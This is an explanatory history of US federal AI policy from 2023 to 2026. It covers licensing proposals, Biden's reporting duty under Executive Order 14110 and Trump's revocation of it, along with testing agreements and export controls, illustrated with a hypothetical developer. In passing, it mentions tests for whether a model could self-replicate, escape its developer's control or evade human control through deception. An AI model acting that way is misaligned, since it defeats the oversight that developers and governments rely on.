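# The 2025 turn in US federal AI policy from risk regulation to deregulation

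## What licensing would have meant, and the weaker tools the government used

In 2025 the second Trump administration replaced the federal government's approach to artificial intelligence (AI). President Biden had treated the most capable AI systems as a possible danger to the public and ordered their developers to report on them. President Trump cancelled that order on January 20, his first day back in office. Over the following months, his administration told foreign governments that regulation threatened the AI industry, renamed the government's AI safety institute, and published an action plan centered on removing rules.

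The United States had no AI licensing system to abolish in 2025, although commentators often describe this turn as the end of AI licensing. A license here means permission that a developer must hold before training or releasing an AI model, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress had never enacted broad federal powers to regulate the development or use of AI. Members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the words "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills. Licensing had got no further than Senate testimony and a framework from two senators. The government did have a handful of weaker tools, some of which superficially resemble a license.

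### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, makes this point in its own definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Developers train these models on clusters of thousands of specialized chips. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that a model begins as a structure filled with random numbers and acquires its abilities as the developer runs enormous amounts of data through it. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so it can spread through theft as well as release. Some companies publish their weights. Anyone can download and modify Meta's Llama models,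 for example.

A rule for frontier models has to define which models it covers, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. A compute threshold instead covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which a developer can estimate from its chips and schedule before training starts. Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is a rough guide to danger, though, and the order set a second threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their skill in cyber operations.

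### Five tools, from weakest to strongest

A hypothetical company, Alder, has just finished training a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its own staff have found that the model is very good at discovering software flaws that a criminal could exploit. Alder wants to release the model next month. Licensing and the weaker tools differ in what Alder must do before the release and what the government can do if it refuses.

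In a *voluntary commitment*, Alder might promise to test the model for dangerous abilities before release. The White House gathered such promises from leading AI companies in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service lists voluntary commitments among the main elements of American AI policy. If Alder skips the tests, officials can complain in public, but they cannot enforce the promise as they would a law.

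A *reporting duty* legally requires Alder to tell the government about the model or its tests. Under Biden's order, that meant describing, among other things, the training it planned, how it protected the model's weights, and what its red teams found when they deliberately attacked the model to expose its flaws. The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies the likely basis as section 705, which allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". But the reporting duty does not give an official who finds Alder's test results alarming any power to delay the release.

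California and New York have since put reporting duties into state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency rules across countries. Both laws also require developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

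*Voluntary pre-release testing* gives government examiners access to the model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration had set up as the AI Safety Institute, does this under agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated their terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If Alder signs, the examiners can run their own attacks on the model before its public release. If Alder declines, or signs and then disregards what they find, the government cannot use the agreement to hold the model back. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling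 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saw the same weakness in the voluntary framework of June 2026, which may leave gaps if major developers stay out or if the review is too short to find the risks.

This tool ranks above the reporting duty here because the government can learn more from it, although Alder's freedom to refuse is a reason to rank it lower. A report contains the results of tests that Alder chose and ran, while examiners with access can look for things that Alder missed or preferred not to look for.

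Under *required testing*, a developer cannot legally refuse to have its models tested. No federal law imposes this on frontier models generally, though several bills would. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, large developers would undergo an outside assessment every six months. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the assessors would need a license from the Commerce Department but the developers would not. If Alder turned the assessors away, it would break the law and face whatever penalty Congress had set. If its model did badly, Alder could still release it under a testing requirement alone. Congress would have to add a power to block the release, which would bring the law close to licensing.

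If the model needs a *license*, Alder may not release it until an agency approves. The agency can refuse, attach conditions or later withdraw its approval, and releasing the model without approval is illegal even if it turns out to be harmless. *AI Model Registries* (2024) distinguishes mandatory standards, which govern how companies carry out an activity, from licenses, which govern who may carry it out. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) points out that penalties come after a violation, while permission comes before the risky act.

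Federal law already requires approval in stages for other hazardous products, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on three examples. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. A drug company must get through laboratory research, clinical trials and agency review before it can sell a new drug. A company needs one approval to build a nuclear reactor and another to run it.

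A government could also require licenses for AI at several stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. The agency could attach conditions at each stage, such as security strong enough to keep spies and disloyal employees away from the weights, tests at intervals during training, and monitoring after release.

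Requiring a license only at release would come too late for some dangers. By then, a thief could have copied Alder's weights during training, and Alder's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. This is the main argument for licensing development too. Smith, who is sympathetic to licensing, concedes the main difficulty, which is that the science of testing AI is still very young. To decide whether to grant a license, an agency needs tests that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. *AI Model Registries* opposes early licensing largely for this reason, since the government would be enforcing standards whose effects nobody yet understood. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, and thought in 2023 that licensing the models of the day might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that regulation can entrench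 large companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

Export controls also involve licenses. A company needs one before it sends a listed technology abroad or makes it available to foreign persons, sometimes including foreigners inside the United States. These rules govern who receives a technology, but they can also affect its release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. *De facto licensing* means that developers in practice wait for government approval although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress uses the phrase for what happened that summer.

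### Orders, rules and statutes

How long each of these tools lasts depends on its legal form. An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). Executive orders appeal to presidents because they can act quickly, without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or an agency to write a rule.

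The next president can revoke an executive order as quickly as it was issued. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). Biden's AI order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Trump revoked in a single document, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

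Revoking the old order did not by itself undo everything agencies had done under it. Trump's order separately instructed two White House officials to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Until that happened, an office or a signed agreement could continue. Other policies never depended on the old order. The government's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, predates it and stayed in effect, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

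An agency rule is harder to remove. The agency writes it under a power that Congress has granted, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires the agency to publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, and publish a final version, which in most cases cannot take effect for at least 30 days. The agency must repeat this procedure to repeal a finished rule, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*. Congress can overturn a rule more quickly by passing a joint resolution that the president signs, after which the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again. A new administration can simply stop unfinished rules, and incoming presidents have often postponed finished ones that had not yet taken effect. The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule on exports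 of AI chips, in May 2025 before it took effect, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

A statute is a law passed by Congress. A president cannot cancel one by executive order, because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

Voluntary commitments and testing agreements need only a willing company. An executive order can impose a reporting duty if an existing statute supports it. A general license for frontier models almost certainly needs a new statute, so Biden could not have created one through an order that Trump could later revoke. LawAI reviewed existing laws one by one and concluded that they could not support a full licensing regime. The closest option it found was a theoretical use of the Defense Production Act, in which the government would allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions. No president has used the allocation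 power since the end of the Cold War. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion through the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political weight. In June 2026, a commentary in Just Security predicted that courts would promptly block a permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis.

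### The agencies

The Commerce Department handles trade and industry policy, and most of the federal offices in this history belong to it. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to national defense. The Office of Management and Budget, which works directly for the president, reviews draft executive orders and instructs agencies on their own use of AI.

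### Timeline

- May 16, 2023: Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, supports licensing requirements in Senate testimony, which Salvador (2024) quotes in *Certified Safe*.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which contains the reporting duty.
- August 2024: AISI announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: Vice President JD Vance warns against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris.
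- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames AISI as CAISI.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
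- August 3, 2026: A White House official confirms that the voluntary framework is final, CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- October 13, 2026: The framework is still unpublished, Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*.

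## Licensing proposals from 2023 to January 2025

Licensing probably had more open support in Congress in May 2023 than at any later point in Biden's term. Two groups of senators later wrote frameworks that included licenses. One group turned its framework into a bill in December 2024 but dropped the word "license", and the bill lapsed 15 days later when that Congress ended. No licensing proposal for frontier models had come to a vote when Biden left office on January 20, 2025.

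| Proposal | What would have needed a license | Who would have issued it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Work on models above a capability threshold | A new agency | Testimony only |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Companies developing advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | No bill |
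| Romney framework, April 2024 | Release of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | One of four candidates, including the Commerce and Energy departments | Became a bill without the license |
| Romney bill, December 2024 | Nothing, but an official could prohibit a release | A new office in the Commerce Department | Introduced, then lapsed |

### Altman's testimony

The best-known call for licensing came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On May 16, 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT, he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his opening statement, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English.

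In his answer, printed in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. Finally, he wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether models met the standards.

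This was full licensing, but Altman did not want it for the models of 2023. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, told the witnesses that she could not envision a licensing scheme that could regulate such a vast technology. Altman replied that licensing would be needed as the industry approached artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and that this might take a long time.

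His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", along with incentives for companies to comply. Registration can be little more than a reporting duty, so Congress could have followed that recommendation without giving anyone the power to stop a model.

The other two witnesses disagreed about licensing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted a review like the one for new drugs. A developer would have to make the case that its product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would check that case before the product was widely released. He also wanted an agency that could recall a product after release. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying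 technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She worried that setting up a new agency would delay work that existing regulators could begin at once. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, answered that those regulators lacked money and legal powers.

The law firm Pillsbury counted Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a new agency at the hearing. The interest was bipartisan, but supporting an agency did not commit a senator to giving it any particular power. Kennedy told Marcus he was not sure he agreed with the drug-style review. Durbin called Congress's record on fast-moving technology humbling and said the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down.

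In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also raised licensing, telling the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to check how people use AI and to license AI software. Altman, who had raised the idea that spring, changed his position in 2025.

### What the Biden administration did instead

In 2023, the White House science office invited public comment on AI policy and asked whether oversight could borrow from industries that use "registration, incentives, certification, or licensing". CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, quoted the question in its July 20 reply and answered with a list of best practices that AI labs should adopt. It also proposed that the government track data centers able to produce frontier models, set minimum cybersecurity standards for them, and require checks on customers who use large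 amounts of compute.

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

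The commitments did not require licenses or give the government power over releases, but the White House presented them as a first step. It announced that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The order followed in October 2023 and imposed a reporting duty but no licensing requirement. In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the duty as a survey, in remarks quoted by LawAI. She said companies had to tell her department whenever they trained a new large language model and share the safety results for review.

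In July 2024, LawAI concluded that a robust licensing regime for frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". It reached this view even though its survey deliberately included powers that the government was unlikely to use, such as a possible power under a 1934 communications law to shut down computers in a national emergency. LawAI added that presidents should not normally create such a large program without Congress, and warned that major new legislation might be years away.

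Biden could still have asked Congress for a licensing law. The voluntary commitments and the reporting duty do not show whether he wanted one, because officials would have had to work with the powers they had whether they favored licensing or opposed it. In January 2025 the administration used existing export control law to require a license for exporting the weights of some advanced models, but it had no comparable power over releases within the United States.

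### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a framework for a licensing law. They had led the Altman hearing as the subcommittee's chair and senior minority member. The first of the framework's five headings was "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body".

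In the one-page text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the senators proposed requiring companies to register with the oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

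This went further than Altman's proposal, which would have required licenses only for later, more powerful systems. GPT-4 had been on the market since March 2023, so OpenAI would have needed a license for the kind of model it was already selling. The reference to facial recognition would also have extended licensing to companies with no frontier models.

The framework was vague about the license. The senators used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably and set no compute threshold. They did not specify when the body could turn a company down or whether a licensed company would need separate approval for each new model. The other four headings added further disputes. Under one, people harmed by AI could sue the companies responsible, and AI companies would not get the legal shield that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

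Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET also noted news reports that a bill was expected. None had appeared by January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which was based on a copy from September 2024. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on advanced AI in 2025, it centered on required testing before deployment.

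### The Romney framework and the Senate roadmap

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led a narrower attempt. In April 2024 he and three other senators, the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King, sent a framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. It dealt only with the danger that a model might help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, leaving aside bias, fraud, jobs and elections.

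The framework, published by the Office of Senator Reed (2024), borrowed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. It applied to models above the threshold that were either general-purpose or intended for sensitive fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. The senators attached different duties to different stages:

- Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big transactions and check who their customers were.
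- Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft.
- Before release, developers would undergo an evaluation and "obtain a license from the oversight entity".

The licenses would have come in tiers. A low-risk model could receive a license for open release, which would let anyone download it, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use. The tiers would have given officials options between full approval and refusal. They also addressed a problem specific to open models, which developers cannot recall once other people have copies.

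This plan required only a notification for training, so a developer could have built and used a dangerous model internally without a license. Apart from the required safeguards and security measures, the plan therefore did little about risks that arise before release.

The senators left open who would issue the licenses, suggesting a new interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. They modeled the committee on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. They invited comments until May 17, 2024, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Senator Reed's office.

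The working group published its own roadmap on May 15, two days before that deadline. Its four members were the Democrats Chuck Schumer (then majority leader) and Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They had held nine forums with more than 150 experts. The roadmap did not propose licenses for AI developers or models.

The Senate AI Working Group asked Senate committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", leaving open whether to require tests at all. It urged companies to test their systems and hold back any that could not meet industry standards, but proposed no penalty for companies that released them anyway. Its largest concrete request was for federal spending on AI innovation outside defense to reach at least $32 billion a year.

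The group did consider some hard restrictions. It asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, which rates citizens by their behavior, and to review whether other uses should be banned or tightly limited. It also asked for criteria for deciding whether and when the government should place export controls on powerful AI systems, and for classifying a system if it would pose a grave risk in an adversary's hands, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear weapons secrets. Classification could restrict a model more severely than a license would, but the senators asked only for a way to decide when it might be justified.

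The roadmap does not mention licensing, which indicates that the four senators did not see it as a point of agreement after a year of meetings. The omission is not quite a rejection, because the senators described the roadmap as a list of areas of consensus rather than a complete menu, and they could hardly have considered all the comments on Romney's framework before the comment period closed. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that they also left most of the drafting to the committees.

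### The Romney bill

Romney's group kept working after the roadmap and, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. They chose the Commerce Department to house a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would report to an under secretary confirmed by the Senate. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

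The hypothetical company Alder has a new model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and is good at finding software flaws. The bill would have covered this model once Americans could use it, because it is general-purpose and above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Alder would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results with a written notice that it planned to release the model. The evaluation could have addressed only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have compared what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do without it.

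The under secretary could then open a review and would have 90 days to complete it. If Alder's safeguards against these risks were insufficient, the under secretary could "prohibit deployment" of the model but would have to explain the decision. Alder could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison, and companies that broke the bill's other rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

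This bill would have given the government a veto over releases, which is close to a license, but Alder would not have needed the office's approval. If the under secretary chose not to open a review, Alder could have released the model. The bill did not expressly forbid a release during a review, although the secretary could have set timelines by regulation. It also contained no procedure for withdrawing a model after release.

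The sponsors publicized this difference. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Hassan's office, they promised a "presumption of approval" to avoid unnecessary obstacles to deployment, although the bill does not contain that phrase. They also called the evaluation a "take-home test" because developers would run it themselves.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described it in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* as the first in Congress to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI. That description is better evidence of how little earlier bills had attempted than of this bill's chances of passing. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, and *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics,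 lists no action after the bill's introduction. It lapsed with all other unfinished bills when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate the same day.

### The House task force report

Two days before Romney introduced his bill, a House task force recommended a different approach. The group, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, published a 273-page report on December 17, 2024 (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025). The report included more than 150 findings and recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap*, 2024).

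The task force's members favored regulation by sector and an incremental approach to new laws, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). A health regulator, for example, would handle AI in medicine, and a financial regulator would handle AI in banking. A license for a frontier model fits badly into such a system because the model does not belong to any one sector. The same model can write software, draft contracts and answer questions about chemistry. The task force's position was much closer to what IBM's Montgomery had asked for in May 2023 than to Altman's licensing agency.

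In its report, the House AI task force said it was unreasonable to expect Congress to act on AI immediately and praised the country's light-touch approach to regulation, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*.

### Was licensing already dead?

A general license needed a new statute, and Congress had not come close to passing one. Only a few senators put their names to either framework, and the one bill that resulted had five sponsors and was introduced two weeks before that Congress ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's count, Congress rarely passed AI bills of any kind, and a federal licensing law would have been especially ambitious.

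The proposals also became weaker over time. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license companies building models like GPT-4. Seven months later, Romney's group wanted to require licenses only for releasing more powerful models that nobody had yet built, and by December 2024 it had replaced the license with a veto. The prison sentences in the final bill were an exception, but they applied only to people who defied a prohibition.

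The best evidence that licensing was already failing under Biden is the roadmap of May 2024. Democrats held the White House and the Senate, the election was almost six months away, and the majority leader, who largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor, had helped write the roadmap. He and his colleagues had just received a framework that included a license, but they did not endorse the idea, and Trump's later victory cannot explain why. The House report is weaker evidence because it appeared after Bloomberg Government had reported that Republicans would soon control both Congress and the White House, although the task force had been at work since February 2024.

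However, a lapsed bill is weak evidence that Congress has given up on an idea. Members often reintroduce a bill several times before it passes. At the Altman hearing, Durbin mentioned that the Judiciary Committee had just approved four bills on the abuse of children online, after the problem had gone almost two decades without attention. Senators could have reintroduced Romney's bill too. Four of its five sponsors were still in the Senate, including the Republican Moran, as were Hawley and Blumenthal.

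Romney hoped that the bill would give Congress and the incoming administration a starting point. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had responded to the Senate roadmap by asking for licenses for the most advanced systems, with developers required to prove that a system was fit for release.

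Congress's inaction is also limited evidence of how lawmakers viewed licensing. Altman wanted licensing for systems much more capable than those of 2023, and Romney's group described its frontier models as "still yet to be developed". Lawmakers who declined to license models that did not exist might have decided differently once such models did, particularly if one had contributed to a disaster.

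This is a good argument that Congress might eventually have given the government power over releases, but a weaker defense of licensing as Altman and the two frameworks had described it. By December 2024 Romney's group had dropped the requirement that developers obtain approval, so reintroducing its bill would have revived only a government veto over releases. Someone would have had to write a true licensing bill almost from scratch. Because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, it would also have needed Republican support, even under a Democratic president.

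Licensing as proposed in 2023 had therefore failed before the administration changed, but the narrower idea of letting officials block a dangerous model still had sponsors. Trump's return made both less likely to become law soon, because his party now controlled Congress and he opposed Biden's approach to AI. But when he revoked Biden's order on January 20, the new Congress was 17 days old, and Romney's former co-sponsors would have had to reintroduce their bill before it could get a vote.

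## Biden's reporting duty and what its revocation changed

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required frontier AI developers to tell the government what they were building, though his administration could not license them. The reporting duty led to one mandatory survey in January 2024 and a proposed rule that would have required quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department finished the rule.

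### Who had to report, and what

The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". Its definition, printed in the Federal Register, required technical features such as broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights). The model also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not take a model out of the definition.

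The order required the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the secretary did so, the reporting duty covered models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second if their machines were in a single data center and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

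Anyone who acquired, built or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and computing power. Model developers had to report their training plans, security measures and red-team results, as well as who owned and held the weights. Their duty began as soon as a company showed "an intent to develop" a covered model.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, developers had to send the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws, use of the model to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not expressly require companies that had not tested for these dangers to start.

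A separate part of section 4.2 required the commerce secretary to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. This part relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### A worked example

The hypothetical company Alder owns a cluster that just reaches the reportable speed of 10^20 operations per second. In late 2023 that was roughly the combined maximum of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training. If the cluster ran at full speed, Alder could reach the threshold for models in:

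10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilization, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. Alder's model, which required 3 × 10^26 operations, would have taken about 87 days.

The cluster threshold therefore covered hardware that could produce a reportable model in about a month. A developer could avoid that threshold by using a slower cluster, but would still have had to report the model, starting at the planning stage. At a tenth of the threshold speed and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 290 days.

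The biological threshold was much easier to reach. Alder's cluster would pass 10^23 operations in 17 minutes at full speed, and a cluster a thousandth as fast, with perhaps 100 chips, would take 12 days. A university laboratory could plausibly have trained a reportable biological model without owning a reportable cluster.

Section 4.2 did not let officials delay a release, and developers risked penalties only for withholding information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is $10,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford 100,000 chips. The Act also allows up to a year in prison for willful refusal, which executives would have taken more seriously.

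A report could still have led to restrictions under a different law. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* pointed out that quarterly reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to restrict through export controls. The report would only have alerted officials to such activities, and their power to restrict Alder would have come from export control law.

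### How the Defense Production Act supplied the authority

The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president power to collect information. Congress specified that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

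In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS argued that the government needed the reports for defense because manufacturers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI models. It said the government had to know which companies were building the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment. The government also had to prepare defense manufacturers for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. Under this last argument, a developer's tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons counted as information about the defense industry's needs.

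### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called this a pilot survey. The Act keeps such answers confidential in most cases, so the public knows little about what the government learned.

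The proposed rule of September 2024 would have made the survey recurring. Any American company planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify BIS by email, with deadlines in January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that stopped training such models would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

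BIS also raised the networking speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

Very few companies would have had to report. BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" exceeded the thresholds, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. The number could have been zero because all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. BIS expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

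If Alder had planned to start its 87-day training run on June 1, it would have had to notify BIS by April 15 and again by July 15. Training would have ended in late August. If Alder had then tested the model and released it in September, its next notification would not have been due until October 15. BIS might have seen the test results only after the release, unless it had happened to ask at the right time. The rule would have given the government good information about planned training, but much less reliable warning about finished models.

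Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought the rule mattered mainly because government officials would learn what to ask and how to interpret the answers, which almost any stricter system would require. The rule also let BIS ask about unlisted subjects.

Bullock expected the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, but BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. In February 2026, a website that tracks federal rules still showed no final version of BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal either, although the order that required it has been revoked.

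### Did Biden misuse the Act?

Prominent Republicans objected to section 4.2 soon after Biden signed the order. They argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to get weapons and supplies made, and that Biden was using it to supervise a civilian industry in peacetime. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made the same argument in its comment on the proposed rule, calling the Act an emergency statute. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, contrasted the Act's purpose with the concerns behind the order, which included algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

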